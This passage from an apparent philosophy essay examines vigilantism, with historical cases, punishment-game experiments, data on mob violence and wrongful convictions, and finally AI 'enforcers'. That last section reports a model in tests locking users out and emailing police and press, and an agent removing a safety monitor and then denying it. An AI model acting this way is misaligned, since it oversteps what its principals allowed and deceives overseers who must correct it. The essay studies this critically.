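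Hancocks (2017), in *Transitional Justice, Punishment and Security*, treats the killing as a standard example of *rough justice*, which individuals or groups carry out without official authorisation. He thinks such punishment is permissible when there is no legitimate state, if it protects people by restraining offenders or deterring others. He adds a principle of parsimony, under which punishers should lean towards leniency.

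Hancocks answers the worry that vigilantes will punish innocent people by pointing out that courts do too. He cites an estimate of nearly 10,000 wrongful convictions in the United States in one year, based on an error rate of 0.5 per cent. Goodin (2019), in *Rough Justice*, similarly argues that there is no sharp line between formal and informal justice, because courts are also imprecise and prone to error. This shows that some risk of error is acceptable, but not how much, so it would not justify vigilantes who punished innocent people far more often than courts do.

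John Locke's limits on punishment would not permit what the fighters did to Gaddafi, even though his guilt was hardly in doubt and Libya had no settled government to try him. Locke lets anyone kill a murderer, but he also requires calm reason, and stabbing Gaddafi with a bayonet was not necessary for reparation or restraint. Once the fighters held him, they could have locked him up until they had set up some sort of court.

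The miners' committees that kept order on the Canadian goldfields fit the defence better. Goodin notes that they yielded without protest as soon as the Mounties appeared, which pleasantly surprised officials in Ottawa. Vigilantes who claim to punish only because nobody else will should be willing to stop once the state takes over.

### A state that won't act for some victims

In 2006, police and officials in Banda, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, did little for poor women. Robinson tells how Sampat Pal Devi's brother-in-law beat her sister and dragged her into the street by her hair. Devi knew the authorities wouldn't help, so she gathered some neighbours, and they chased him down and beat him with metal rods and a child's cricket bat. She later founded the Gulabi Gang, whose members wear pink saris and punish wife-beaters and rapists whom the authorities leave alone. It has reportedly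 grown to about 20,000 women.

Ahmad considers the gang morally justified. The argument from a broken bargain is strongest here, because the state forbade these women to punish their attackers while withholding the protection that was supposed to make the ban fair. On Nozick's theory, an association that stops people from enforcing their own rights owes them compensation, and these women weren't getting it. Even the argument that a court is special because everyone has an equal say in it does little to support officials who ignore people for being poor and female.

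The first beating involved no hearing, but the man had attacked his wife in public, so there was little doubt about what he had done. A group of 20,000 must hear about most cases second-hand, so MacDonald's worries about evidence become much more serious.

The case is also a problem for two of the vigilantes' defenders. One of Robinson's rules forbids action unless the larger society clearly condemns the offence, yet he describes Banda as a place where people regarded domestic abuse as a fact of life. The gang passes his test only if "society" means India rather than the district. Rebekah Locke's appeal to the morality of the community has the same problem. John Locke's law of nature avoids it, because what a husband owes his wife doesn't depend on the community's approval.

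Goodin and Hancocks also argue that rough justice can force official justice to improve. By 2011 members of the gang had won twenty-one seats in local elections, and village leaders had become somewhat more willing to listen to women. But a state under pressure may overreact. Robinson credits the armed patrols of the Harlem pastor Oberia Dempsey with helping to push New York politicians to act, and in 1973 the state adopted severe mandatory sentences for drug possession.

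### A state that acted and acquitted

In October 1890 gunmen killed David Hennessy, the police chief of New Orleans. The city tried nine men of Italian origin, and in March 1891 the jury acquitted six and reached no verdict on the other three. Many people believed someone had bribed the jury. The next day a crowd broke into the prison and killed eleven Italian and Italian American prisoners. Three had been acquitted, three had been tried without a verdict, and five had not yet stood trial.

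Rebekah Locke counts an acquittal as a failure of the state if the jurors were bribed or intimidated, or if the court threw out evidence because the police had obtained it illegally. Robinson thinks the public readily accepts acquittals that result from honest doubt as necessary to avoid convicting innocent people, but resents rules that free someone who is clearly guilty. On the broken-bargain argument, Ben bargained for a fair trial, since no court could promise to convict every robber. An honest acquittal therefore keeps the bargain even if Ann did rob him.

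A corrupt acquittal breaks the promise, but it doesn't show that the defendant is guilty. Acquitted defendants are also more likely to be innocent than defendants in general. Suppose a court tries 90 guilty people and 10 innocent ones, and acquits 18 of the guilty and 9 of the innocent. Innocent people make up a tenth of the defendants but a third of those acquitted. A vigilante who punished everyone the court acquitted would therefore choose his victims from the group most likely to be innocent.

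The theories come closest to agreeing about New Orleans.

| What private people may do to the offender | Libya, 2011 | Banda, 2006 | New Orleans, 1891 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Locke | Punish in proportion | Punish in proportion, if no court will hear the victim | Nothing, unless the court was corrupt |
| Pufendorf | Use force until he is no longer a threat | Defend the victim | Nothing |
| Kant | Hold him and set up a court | Defend the victim | Nothing |
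| Nozick | Punish by a reliable method | Punish by a reliable method | Nothing by the crowd's method |
| Brennan | Defend people; no firm view on punishment | Defend the victim; no firm view on punishment | Nothing in defence, since he is in prison |
| Rebekah Locke | Punish, if certain of his guilt | Punish, if certain of his guilt | Punish, if certain of his guilt and the acquittal was a failure |

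### Who decides that the state has failed

The crowd in New Orleans would have said that the state had failed, so it matters who gets to decide whether it has. Brennan faced a similar question from a law professor, who objected that letting people break unjust laws would let them break any law they thought was unjust. Brennan replied that people may break only laws that actually are unjust. Every moral theory tells people what to do in certain circumstances, and people can misjudge their circumstances whichever theory they follow. Brennan also requires that people who use defensive force reasonably believe it is necessary.

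This is a good reply to the charge that sincerity would excuse anything. The crowd had no permission to kill the prisoners, however sure it was about the bribes. But the reply doesn't help the constable, Cara and Dan if they reasonably disagree about whether the court has failed. Kant's complaint was that Cara would be imposing her answer on the others, which she would do even if she were right. MacDonald adds that Brennan doesn't ask whether people outside idealised cases are likely to know enough before they attack an official.

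Brennan thinks people are more likely to obey when they shouldn't than to resist when they shouldn't. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65 per cent of participants kept giving what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because the man in charge told them to. In Solomon Asch's, about three quarters of participants went along at least once with a group that was plainly wrong about the lengths of some lines. These results are a reason not to urge obedience on people who witness police brutality. Asch's experiment gives less support to private punishment, because someone in an angry crowd may also be going along with the group.

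Robinson's rules about warning the government and publishing reasons would at least expose a vigilante's judgment to criticism, but they wouldn't stop people from claiming too much. In *The Paradox of Vigilance*, Smith interviewed the South African leader John Magolego, who seemed to mind the word "vigilante" less than its association with purposeless violence. Magolego said that his group's beatings were deliberate and corrected a failing state, which most vigilantes could also say of their own violence.

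If everyone may act on such a judgment, the losers in any dispute can reopen it. Philosophy, et cetera's *Vigilantism and Civic Respect* (2006) argues that collective decision-making would break down if people could reject any outcome they strongly disagreed with. The essay still looks for a "failsafe" to shock a complacent public when all legal routes fail. Rebekah Locke's safeguard is instead that anyone else may punish a vigilante who goes too far. But the feud between Ann's and Ben's families began that way, with each family believing it was correcting an excess.

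Robinson shows that people can use the same excuse, that the authorities have done too little about drugs, for very different actions. Residents of a Philadelphia neighbourhood picketed crack houses and boarded them up. In Detroit, two men burned one down. A jury acquitted them despite overwhelming evidence, and people elsewhere in the city soon attacked other houses. In Baltimore in 1973, a group calling itself Black October shot a suspected heroin trafficker before his trial. Robinson explains this range by arguing that the law draws a bright line, and people who have crossed it have little to guide them on where to stop.

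### Vigilance committees and lynching

Defenders of vigilantism often cite San Francisco's first Committee of Vigilance. According to Robinson, the gold rush had filled the city with newcomers who would trade a vote for a free beer, and they elected officials who were often in league with criminal gangs. In 1851 citizens formed a committee that advertised for members, tried suspects in public and published reports of its actions. When officials threatened to prosecute some of its leaders, hundreds of members demanded to stand trial with them. The committee disbanded after voters elected better officials.

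In 1856, the city's second committee used the same name and made the same complaint about crime. Goodin cites historians who say it railed against Catholics, Jews, immigrants, black people and labour leaders, and tried to take control of the city from Irish Democrats. Some American vigilance committees wrote constitutions, heard testimony and decided cases by majority vote, so they could have met several of MacDonald's and Robinson's requirements and still chosen their targets out of prejudice.

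Lynch mobs also claimed to be doing what the law would not. As late as 1938, senators blocking a bill against lynching described lynching as a response to the rape of white women by black men. Many scholars reject that account. Goodin notes that lynchings were often public spectacles, not private acts of redress, which suggests they were meant to keep black people subordinate. Dorlin, in *Vigilantism, or the Birth of the Racial State*, goes further and places the American vigilante in a tradition that treated some people as natural enemies of property, the family and white society.

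Defenders reply that lynch mobs meet none of their conditions for justified vigilantism. Southern courts readily convicted black defendants, so the law hadn't failed in the way the mobs claimed, and many victims were innocent. Robinson says people shouldn't judge all vigilantism by the Klan. This is fair up to a point, since one person's false claim of self-defence doesn't take away everyone else's right to defend themselves.

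But a permission that anyone may use most helps people with numbers and weapons, and the state seldom neglects them. In Louisiana, white mobs could act openly, while members of the Deacons hid their identities because they feared what officials would do to them. The defenders' best answer is that the mobs acted without caring whether philosophers thought it permissible, so denying the permission would mainly have restrained people like Hicks. That answer works for the guards at his house, who were there to stop an attack. It would be much less convincing if they had gone out the next day to punish the Klansmen they thought were responsible.

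## Evidence on what happens when private people punish

Much of the dispute about private punishment depends on predictions of how people behave. John Locke expected people to punish too harshly in their own cases and hardly at all in other people's. In the feud between Ann's and Ben's families, each side overrates its injuries and retaliates every time. Most defenders of a state monopoly also assume that courts make fewer mistakes than private people do. Researchers have tested the claims about bias and feuds mainly with games played for small sums of money. There are also some field data on mobs and police, and one careful estimate of how often American courts sentence innocent people to death.

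### Paying to punish

The standard experiment is a public goods game. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had groups of four students play it for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, worth real money, and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to all four players, whether or not they had contributed. If nobody contributed, each player ended with 20 tokens. If everybody contributed everything, each ended with 32. But a player who kept all 20 while the other three contributed everything would end with 44, so everyone had a reason to free-ride.

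In a second version, players saw what the others had contributed and could then spend tokens to punish them. Each token spent took three from the player being punished. People who cared only about money would never punish in the last round, because it costs tokens and earns none. If all players were like this and knew it, they would have no reason to fear punishment in earlier rounds either. Many people punish anyway. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, compares his results with those of the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, who found that average contributions rose from 7.5 to 17 units out of 20 when members of a fixed group could punish one another. When players changed groups every round, average contributions rose from 3.7 to 11.5.

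Both results support Locke's view that punishment deters people who aren't restrained by good intentions. The result with changing groups also suggests that he was a little too pessimistic about people's willingness to punish on others' behalf. A player who fined a free rider and then moved to another group had paid for better behaviour that would mostly benefit someone else. But she had just lost money to the free rider, so she is more like Ben than Cara. Players also didn't have to work out who was guilty, because the computer displayed everyone's contribution.

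### Fining the people who paid

Herrmann and colleagues ran their game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In Boston, players mostly punished as Locke would have wished. They spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing someone who had contributed up to ten tokens less than they had, and 2.74 on someone who had contributed at least eleven less. In other cities, many players also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and they found some of it in every city. In some cities, players punished generous people as harshly as free riders.

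Where antisocial punishment was common, the power to punish did little to increase cooperation. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities, ordered from least to most antisocial punishment.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
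| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Contributions were higher with punishment in 11 of the 16 cities, though the statistical evidence was weak in some of them. The other five showed no significant difference. Cities varied much less in how severely players punished free riders than in how severely they punished everyone else.

Revenge is a likely motive. Players never learned who had fined them, but they could guess it was someone who had contributed more. Across the cities as a whole, the more punishment players received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they handed out in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest other motives, including a taste for dominance and resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad.

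Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. This is a problem for the defence of vigilantes in failing states, because people may punish worst where they most need to do it themselves. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that private sanctions may work better alongside good courts than in place of them. Sixteen groups of students are a small sample for a claim about countries, and another factor, such as trust in strangers, could explain both the weak courts and the misdirected fines. But the finding counts against assuming that neighbours will punish sensibly when policing stops.

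### Whether punishment pays for itself

Even well-aimed punishment costs both the punisher and the offender money, so a group may cooperate more and still end up poorer. Results from earlier experiments differed on how often this happens, partly because the experiments used different group sizes, prices and rules.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once. They recruited 7,100 people online and ran 360 versions, with groups of 2 to 20 players and games of 1 to 30 rounds. Each version with punishment was matched with one that was identical except that nobody could punish. They looked for patterns in the first 320 versions and then checked those patterns on 40 new ones, which they ran 8 to 12 times each.

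Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had in the first wave, and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and nobody is fined, and 1 means that everybody contributes everything. Average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

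The effect of punishment varied widely around the averages. In one version of the game from the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81. Whether players could communicate predicted the effect of punishment better than any other feature of the game, but the features also interacted. For example, how much a longer game improved the effect of punishment depended on whether players could communicate.

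So there may be no general answer to whether a village is better off when everyone may punish. That matters for Locke, who justifies punishment by how it contributes to people's safety. However, measured by earnings, a token taken from a free rider is a loss like any other. Someone who thinks Ann deserves her month in the barn, or has forfeited any right to complain about it, may give her loss less weight, and would then judge private punishment more favorably than someone who goes by earnings alone.

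### When the offender can hit back

Most early experiments protected punishers from direct retaliation, a protection Cara doesn't have. Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which players learned who had fined them and could fine those people in return. Of his 84 participants, 24 played control sessions without this stage.

In public good games where groups stayed together, players punished 91 times, and the people they punished retaliated 30 per cent of the time. About 41 per cent of those retaliations were heavier than the original punishment, and 44 per cent were equal to it. When players changed groups every round, they punished 136 times and faced retaliation about a quarter of the time, mostly no heavier than the original punishment. The abstract of the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), also reports that players retaliated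 against about a quarter of all punishments.

These figures make the feud between Ann's and Ben's families look less typical. In that example every injury brought a reply, but even in the fixed groups only about one punishment in eight led to a heavier one in return. However, the game could not have produced a long feud, because players could reply only once and received new numbers each round, so nobody could recognise an earlier opponent.

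The threat of retaliation seems to have done more damage than the retaliation itself. Players punished less often than those in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, and fines were less likely to change behaviour. In fixed groups, 30 per cent of those fined contributed more afterwards, compared with 89 per cent in the earlier experiment. Contributions started at around 12 units and sank to about 3.5. One player spent most of his money on fining the rest of his group, failed to change their behaviour, and then contributed less himself. In six rounds out of ten, the fixed groups earned less than they had without punishment, and the changing groups did so in nine out of ten. Locke's remark that offenders who resist make punishment dangerous fits these results better than his fear of vengeful victims does.

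A simple three-person game comes closer to Cara's position, because the punisher is not the victim. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014) reports that many people were willing to take revenge on an outsider who had punished them, and that the threat of revenge made outsiders much less willing to punish. Yet people behaved just as selfishly whether or not revenge was possible. Perhaps punishment by outsiders had not deterred them much anyway. If so, Cara would run a real risk for a small gain in safety, at least when she and Ann will never deal with each other again.

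### Returning a blow

People may escalate a fight even when they are trying to be fair. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) tested this with six pairs of people. A motor pressed on one person's fingertip with a quarter of a newton, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger. The researchers had told each person to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force grew by an average of 38 per cent at each turn, nearly twice the 20 per cent bias in the feud example.

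This seems to happen because the brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and weakens the resulting sensations. People feel a force they produce themselves as about half as strong as the same force from outside, so they press too hard when they try to match an outside force.

A second experiment suggests that this does not prove every victim will punish too much. Twelve people tried to reproduce a force applied to their own fingers. They pressed much too hard when they pressed directly, but were far more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Bolting a barn door is more like moving a joystick than pressing on a finger. The finding may explain why two children in a fight each insist that the other hit harder. It gives no reason to think that Ben would misjudge the length of a sentence, though he might for other reasons, such as anger.

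Anger is easier to address. UChicago News' *Why fight?* describes seven experiments in which more than 1,000 people in public places in Chicago could give money to someone else or take it. Some people responded to a perceived slight by taking more than they had lost. Encouraging them to deliberate, even with very simple questions, made this less common. That fits Locke's demand for calm reason. A court helps an angry victim partly by making him wait and answer questions, and the first village could arrange this before it had a court.

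### One punisher instead of many

A single authority should help if private punishers punish the wrong people and provoke one another. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (2016) compares central and private punishment when players' information about one another is accurate, moderately unreliable, or almost worthless. The two produced similar overall results at either extreme. When the information was moderately unreliable, private punishment escalated and wasted a lot of money, but it also kept cooperation going for longer. Players who could fine one another often fined cooperators, which the central authority did not.

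This supports Nozick's concern with unreliable methods more than it supports a general preference for the state. If Ann robbed Ben in front of three witnesses, Cara and a court might do equally well. The village has more to gain from a single judge when the only evidence is a glimpse of someone on the road at dusk. The gain would go mainly to people like Dan, who might otherwise be punished by mistake. Robberies would not necessarily become less common, because cooperation in the experiment was no higher under a monopoly.

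Outside the laboratory, a group has to find an honest central punisher, because no experimenter can write one into the rules. Diekmann and Przepiorka, in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, note that the usual argument for centralised punishment assumes a legitimate authority without explaining how a group moves from private punishment to having one. Their experiment suggests that the change could begin with differences in people's ability to punish, so that the job falls to whoever can do it most easily. This resembles Nozick's account of how one protective association comes to dominate the others. However, the people best able to punish may not be the fairest.

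### Mobs and police alarms in South Africa

Outside the laboratory, private punishment can be fatal. Mobs in South Africa kill an average of two people a day, according to *How the State Discourages Vigilantism* (Wilke 2025). An earlier version of the research, *How Does the State Replace the Community?* (Wilke 2023), quotes a witness who saw neighbours stone a man to death within minutes because he had snatched a woman's bag.

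The political scientist Anna Wilke reports that mobs tend to punish more harshly than the state, especially for petty crimes, and often act on weak evidence. Mobs seldom attack offenders much stronger than themselves, such as armed drug dealers. Locke saw the same two problems in the state of nature, where judges are biased and people often lack the power to punish the strong. In many places people also want to punish witches, which states typically refuse to do, so a mob's idea of the law of nature can differ a lot from Locke's.

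Gail Super's *Volatile Sovereignty* studies informal settlements in Khayelitsha, a township on the edge of Cape Town, where street committees hold trials, local patrols recover stolen goods, and residents banish or beat offenders. Judging private enforcement only by the number of deaths would miss these practices, which are more widespread than mob killings. Some of them are close to the reparation and restraint that Locke had in mind.

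Wilke doubts that ineffective policing, a common explanation for mob violence, fully accounts for it, because South Africa has one of the world's highest rates of mob violence even though its police are more capable than those of most countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Other writers point to the violence of apartheid and the distrust of the police it left behind.

Wilke tested whether better access to police would make people less willing to join a mob. She worked with a non-profit in a poor township where 55 per cent of people without an alarm thought the police would take more than two hours to reach an emergency or would never come. In 2018 she randomly chose 100 of 250 homes to receive an alarm that sent the household's name and location to officers at the local station.

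One month later, she asked residents what they would do if the community caught a suspect. They could choose to argue for handing him to the police, stand by while others beat him, or join in. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to join the violence averaged 0.24 in homes without an alarm and about 0.08 less in homes with one. After eight months the overall difference had shrunk to about 0.01, which could easily be chance. But a difference of 0.10 remained among households that had originally thought vigilantes were unlikely to be arrested. People with alarms were also more willing to turn to the police after both one and eight months.

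These are answers to a hypothetical question. Wilke did not ask whether people had taken part in real attacks, because she didn't want them to incriminate themselves. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that the alarms changed what people said they would do, at least for a while, but it doesn't establish that fewer suspects were beaten.

Drawing on a second experiment that gave people information, she concludes that the change came about because alarm owners had become more afraid of going to prison for vigilantism, not because better service had won them over. They were just as ready as before to call their neighbours for help during an attack, which is legal.

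In Locke's account, people give up punishing because they get something better in return. Wilke's results suggest that a state can discourage private punishment without persuading anyone that it has an exclusive right to punish. Almost half of the people without alarms opposed prison even for vigilantes who had killed a suspect. At the start of the study, more than a quarter of the women she interviewed expected poor service from the police but thought the police would arrest vigilantes. These women could reasonably complain that the state was holding them to the bargain without keeping its own side. Even so, all but 27 of the 358 people interviewed at the start were interested in the alarm, perhaps because a mob is little help against a gang with guns.

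### Innocent people on death row

Courts also punish innocent people, and it is hard to find out how often because courts do not knowingly convict them. In 2006 the American judge Antonin Scalia put the error rate of criminal convictions in the United States at 0.027 per cent. He divided the number of known exonerations by the number of all felony convictions, which assumes that every wrongful conviction had already been discovered.

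Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, made a better estimate by studying the cases that get the most attention. Their study covered 7,482 people sentenced to death in American courts between 1973 and 2004, of whom 117 (1.6 per cent) had been exonerated. That figure understates the rate of false conviction, because lawyers and judges look hard for mistakes while a prisoner faces execution but mostly stop if the sentence is reduced to life in prison. More than a third of the prisoners had their sentences reduced in this way and left death row without being exonerated. Prisoners no longer facing execution were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate of those still facing it.

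To correct for this, Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. They counted each prisoner only for as long as he faced execution, then estimated that at least 4.1 per cent would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed on death row (95 per cent confidence interval, 2.8 to 5.2 per cent). That would be about 307 of the 7,482 prisoners. If a tenth of exonerated prisoners were in fact guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7 per cent. But the method misses prisoners whose innocence is never discovered, and Gross and colleagues think 4.1 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high.

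They warn against applying the figure to other crimes, because police may pursue murders even when the evidence is weak, which would make mistakes more common. They also write that nobody had a reliable estimate of false convictions in any other setting. Little evidence therefore supports the 0.5 per cent rate that Hancocks used in his defence of rough justice.

Ordinary cases get far less care. About 95 per cent of American felony convictions come from plea bargains, in which the defendant admits guilt and nobody presents evidence. Most people convicted of serious crimes in the United States therefore never have the kind of trial that philosophers usually have in mind when they contrast Cara's barn with a court, where the accused can question witnesses and answer the charge.

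The known causes of wrongful convictions offer some support to both sides. According to *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, perjury or false accusation was a factor in 64.7 per cent of recorded American exonerations, official misconduct in 61.6 per cent, and mistaken identification in 27.1 per cent, with many cases having several causes. Misconduct by police and prosecutors is a good reason not to trust a court merely because it is public. But a vigilante can also hide evidence that doesn't suit her, and she would have to rely on the same lying or mistaken witnesses.

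Gross and colleagues could estimate the courts' errors only because courts keep records and sometimes reopen cases. When a mob kills a suspect, there is no transcript and he can't appeal. We therefore have no comparable error rate for the South African killings, and these figures don't prove that courts are more accurate than mobs. It is still reasonable to think they are, given how quickly mobs act and how little evidence they often need. There is much less reason to think courts are more accurate than a careful person like Cara, who has little in common with a mob except that nobody authorised her.

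### What an error rate could settle

There is considerable support for Locke's claim that private people often punish badly, though they seem to err as much by punishing the wrong people as by punishing the right ones too harshly. There is less evidence that private punishment leads to feuds. In Nikiforakis's game, most punishments drew no retaliation, and fear of retaliation mainly kept people from punishing at all. The claim that public enforcement does better is most plausible where the facts are unclear and the authority is honest, but the villagers can't learn from an experiment whether their own authority will be honest.

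Suppose better data showed that a thousand careful vigilantes punished innocent people a quarter as often as the local court did, without starting any feuds. Wellman would have to ask whether that court was still adequate. Nozick's association would lose its reason for stopping Cara, since her method would be safer than its own. A follower of Locke would have to reconsider whether the villagers had made a good bargain.

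Evidence about mistakes would not require Kant and Harel to change their minds. When they argue that accuracy is not enough, they already grant that Cara has the right offender and the right sentence. Their argument is about whose judgment Ann has to live under. A survey could measure how many people resent being judged by a neighbour, but the people Wilke interviewed disagreed even about whether killing a suspect deserves prison, and counting their opinions would not establish who was right.

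## Whether an AI enforcer would be a private vigilante

Few human vigilantes could punish more accurately than a court, but software may be better placed to do so. An AI system has no savings for Ann to steal and no family to avenge, and it can read a year of accounts faster than Cara can question one witness. Kant's followers asked whether accuracy would be enough to give an imaginary careful neighbour the right to punish, and for AI systems that question is becoming a practical one.

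An AI enforcer is an artificial system that detects, reports, stops or punishes breaches of law or morality. Suppose Ann has given up robbery and now runs an investment firm in a country with working courts. She pays old clients with new clients' money, and Ben has put his savings into the firm.

### Four kinds of AI enforcement

Ann's firm uses an AI assistant to keep its books. The assistant finds the fraud and emails the police, although nobody told it to. This is reporting, because the assistant leaves the rest to an authority. It would be punishing the firm if it blocked the firm's bank accounts for thirty days as a penalty for the fraud.

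Both versions are plausible. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 had acted similarly in tests. When testers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a computer's command line and an instruction to act boldly, it often locked users out of systems or emailed the police and the press.

AI companies themselves also report people. According to the *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants its models to behave, the company automatically monitors for breaches of its usage policies. After a human review, it may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. States can automate enforcement too, for example with a system that detects speeding cars and posts fines to the drivers without an official reviewing each case.

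The definitions of vigilantism sort these cases as follows, if we ignore for the moment that their authors had human beings in mind.

| | Assistant emails the police | Assistant freezes accounts as a penalty | Company refers flagged chats | State system issues fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston | No: no force | No, unless blocking money counts as force | No: no force | No: not private |
| Dumsday | No: no violence | No: no violence | No: no violence | No: no violence |
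| Bateson | Depends on what "extralegal" means | Yes | Depends on what "extralegal" means | No, if the law allows the fines |
| MacDonald | No: neither punishment nor violence | Yes on his earlier definition, no on the classical one | No: neither punishment nor violence | No: the agency has formal authority |
| Any unauthorised private enforcement | Only if the search or the report was unauthorised | Yes | Only if the company exceeds what the law and its users allow | No: not private |

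The frozen accounts are the clearest case of vigilantism, but only because of the purpose of the freeze. If Ann is about to send Ben's savings abroad, blocking the transfer for an afternoon protects him, and blocking it until the police arrive is something like an arrest. The block becomes a punishment if it is kept on after the money is safe to make Ann suffer for what she did.

The email is harder to call vigilantism, since anyone may report a crime. The assistant's earlier conduct could be more of a problem. If the firm gave it access only to the invoices and it went through Ann's private messages to build a case, it carried out an unauthorised investigation, which counts as vigilantism under the broader definitions. OpenAI lists whistleblowing and vigilantism as separate examples of enforcement, which seems right.

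### The machine or its maker

Johnston describes vigilantes as citizens, Dumsday says they care about justice or the good of the community, and Siegel says they have a political vision made up of beliefs, values and fears. People disagree about whether software has any of these characteristics. When software freezes fraudsters' accounts, it is often easier to say who decided that it should.

If the developer built the assistant to punish people, the developer is the vigilante, even if nobody at the company was involved at the time. A farmer who sets a spring gun for poachers is responsible for whoever it shoots in the same way. If Ben tricked the assistant into punishing Ann, Ben is the vigilante. The difficult case is one in which nobody wanted the freeze, because the developer had forbidden it and Ann didn't ask for it. The developer may have been careless, but that doesn't make it a vigilante,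 just as a man isn't a vigilante because his dog bites a burglar, so either the assistant is the vigilante or nobody is.

Ann's employees can't be paid while the accounts are frozen, and they will mainly want to know who is responsible. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that the law has yet to settle who is liable when a machine wrongly discloses information. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, proposes treating AI agents as "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have rights. A court could then find that the assistant broke a duty to Ann without deciding whether the assistant cares about justice, but the court would still need to find a person or company to pay the wages.

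The maker matters even when it didn't intend a particular freeze. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, because that would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If one company's assistant kept the books of a million firms and froze accounts whenever it found serious wrongdoing, the company's idea of serious wrongdoing would bind all of them. The company would then be closer to an unelected legislator than to Cara, who judged her neighbours one at a time.

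### Whether a machine could hold Locke's right

If there were no law, and the first village had an AI system that could bolt the barn door, would the system have the same natural right as Cara to lock Ann up?

Locke bases the natural right to punish on equality. In section 4 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he says that creatures of the same species and rank, born to the same advantages and able to use the same faculties, should be equal, with none subject to another. In section 6 he adds that we can't suppose people were "made for one another's uses", as he thinks the lower animals were made for ours. An AI system is a different kind of thing, and a company made it for people to use. Nobody can change Cara's conscience overnight, but Slavkovik and colleagues point out that the producer of an artificial agent can monitor and change both its behaviour and its internal workings, while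 the user can adjust only its behaviour.

Species may matter less than personhood, however. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke discusses a parrot that was said to hold conversations. He thought people who heard a parrot reason would call it "a very intelligent rational parrot" and not a man. But he distinguished being a man from being a person. He called "person" a forensic term, which applies to intelligent agents "capable of a law, and happiness, and misery". A rational parrot or a machine might therefore be a person.

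Current AI systems can read a statute and reason about how it applies, so they are arguably capable of a law. Nobody has established whether they can be happy or miserable, and this matters because Locke's power to punish is reciprocal. If the system may punish Ann, then Ann may punish the system when it wrongs her. Locke wants punishment to make a crime "an ill bargain" for the offender, which is impossible if the offender can't be made worse off. Ann also couldn't demand reparation from a machine that owns nothing.

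The argument from equality therefore doesn't apply to current AI systems, and it leaves open what non-equals may do. Greater intelligence wouldn't give an AI authority to punish either. Locke says in section 54 that virtue and merit may place some people above the common level but give them no authority over the rest.

Forfeiture might still permit the system to punish Ann. Simmons thinks that Ann lost her protection against everyone when she robbed Ben. If "everyone" includes anything that owes her a duty, a machine with duties would no longer owe her that protection. I doubt this matters much, because Cara can use a machine to exercise her own right, just as she can use a rope. Locke's limits then apply to her, and she needs good reason to trust the machine's output about Ann.

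### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* limits a model to goals that follow from its instructions, and neither developers nor users can override this rule. The model must not adopt goals such as earning revenue for OpenAI, avoiding shutdown, or "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)".

The rule treats enforcing the law as one more goal that a model might acquire for itself, like staying switched on, and contains no claim that models are bad judges. A bank could still tell a model to look for fraud and alert the compliance department, because the bank would have set that goal. The rule forbids the assistant at Ann's firm from taking up the job unasked. In a more everyday example from the same document, a user has fallen out with a colleague. The model may suggest what to say, but it must never contact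 the colleague on its own to sort things out.

OpenAI thus allows its staff to do something that it forbids its models to do. This is consistent if the point is that an accountable person should decide. It would be harder to defend if reviewers approved whatever the software flagged.

OpenAI reorganised the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This doesn't authorise a model to deal with Ann itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. He quotes a passage saying that a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what society should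 choose. The model should raise its concerns and leave the decision to people. He also notes a new instruction not to get round prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly, so a model that may not freeze Ann's accounts may not ask another agent to do it.

Written rules don't guarantee that an AI will follow them. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

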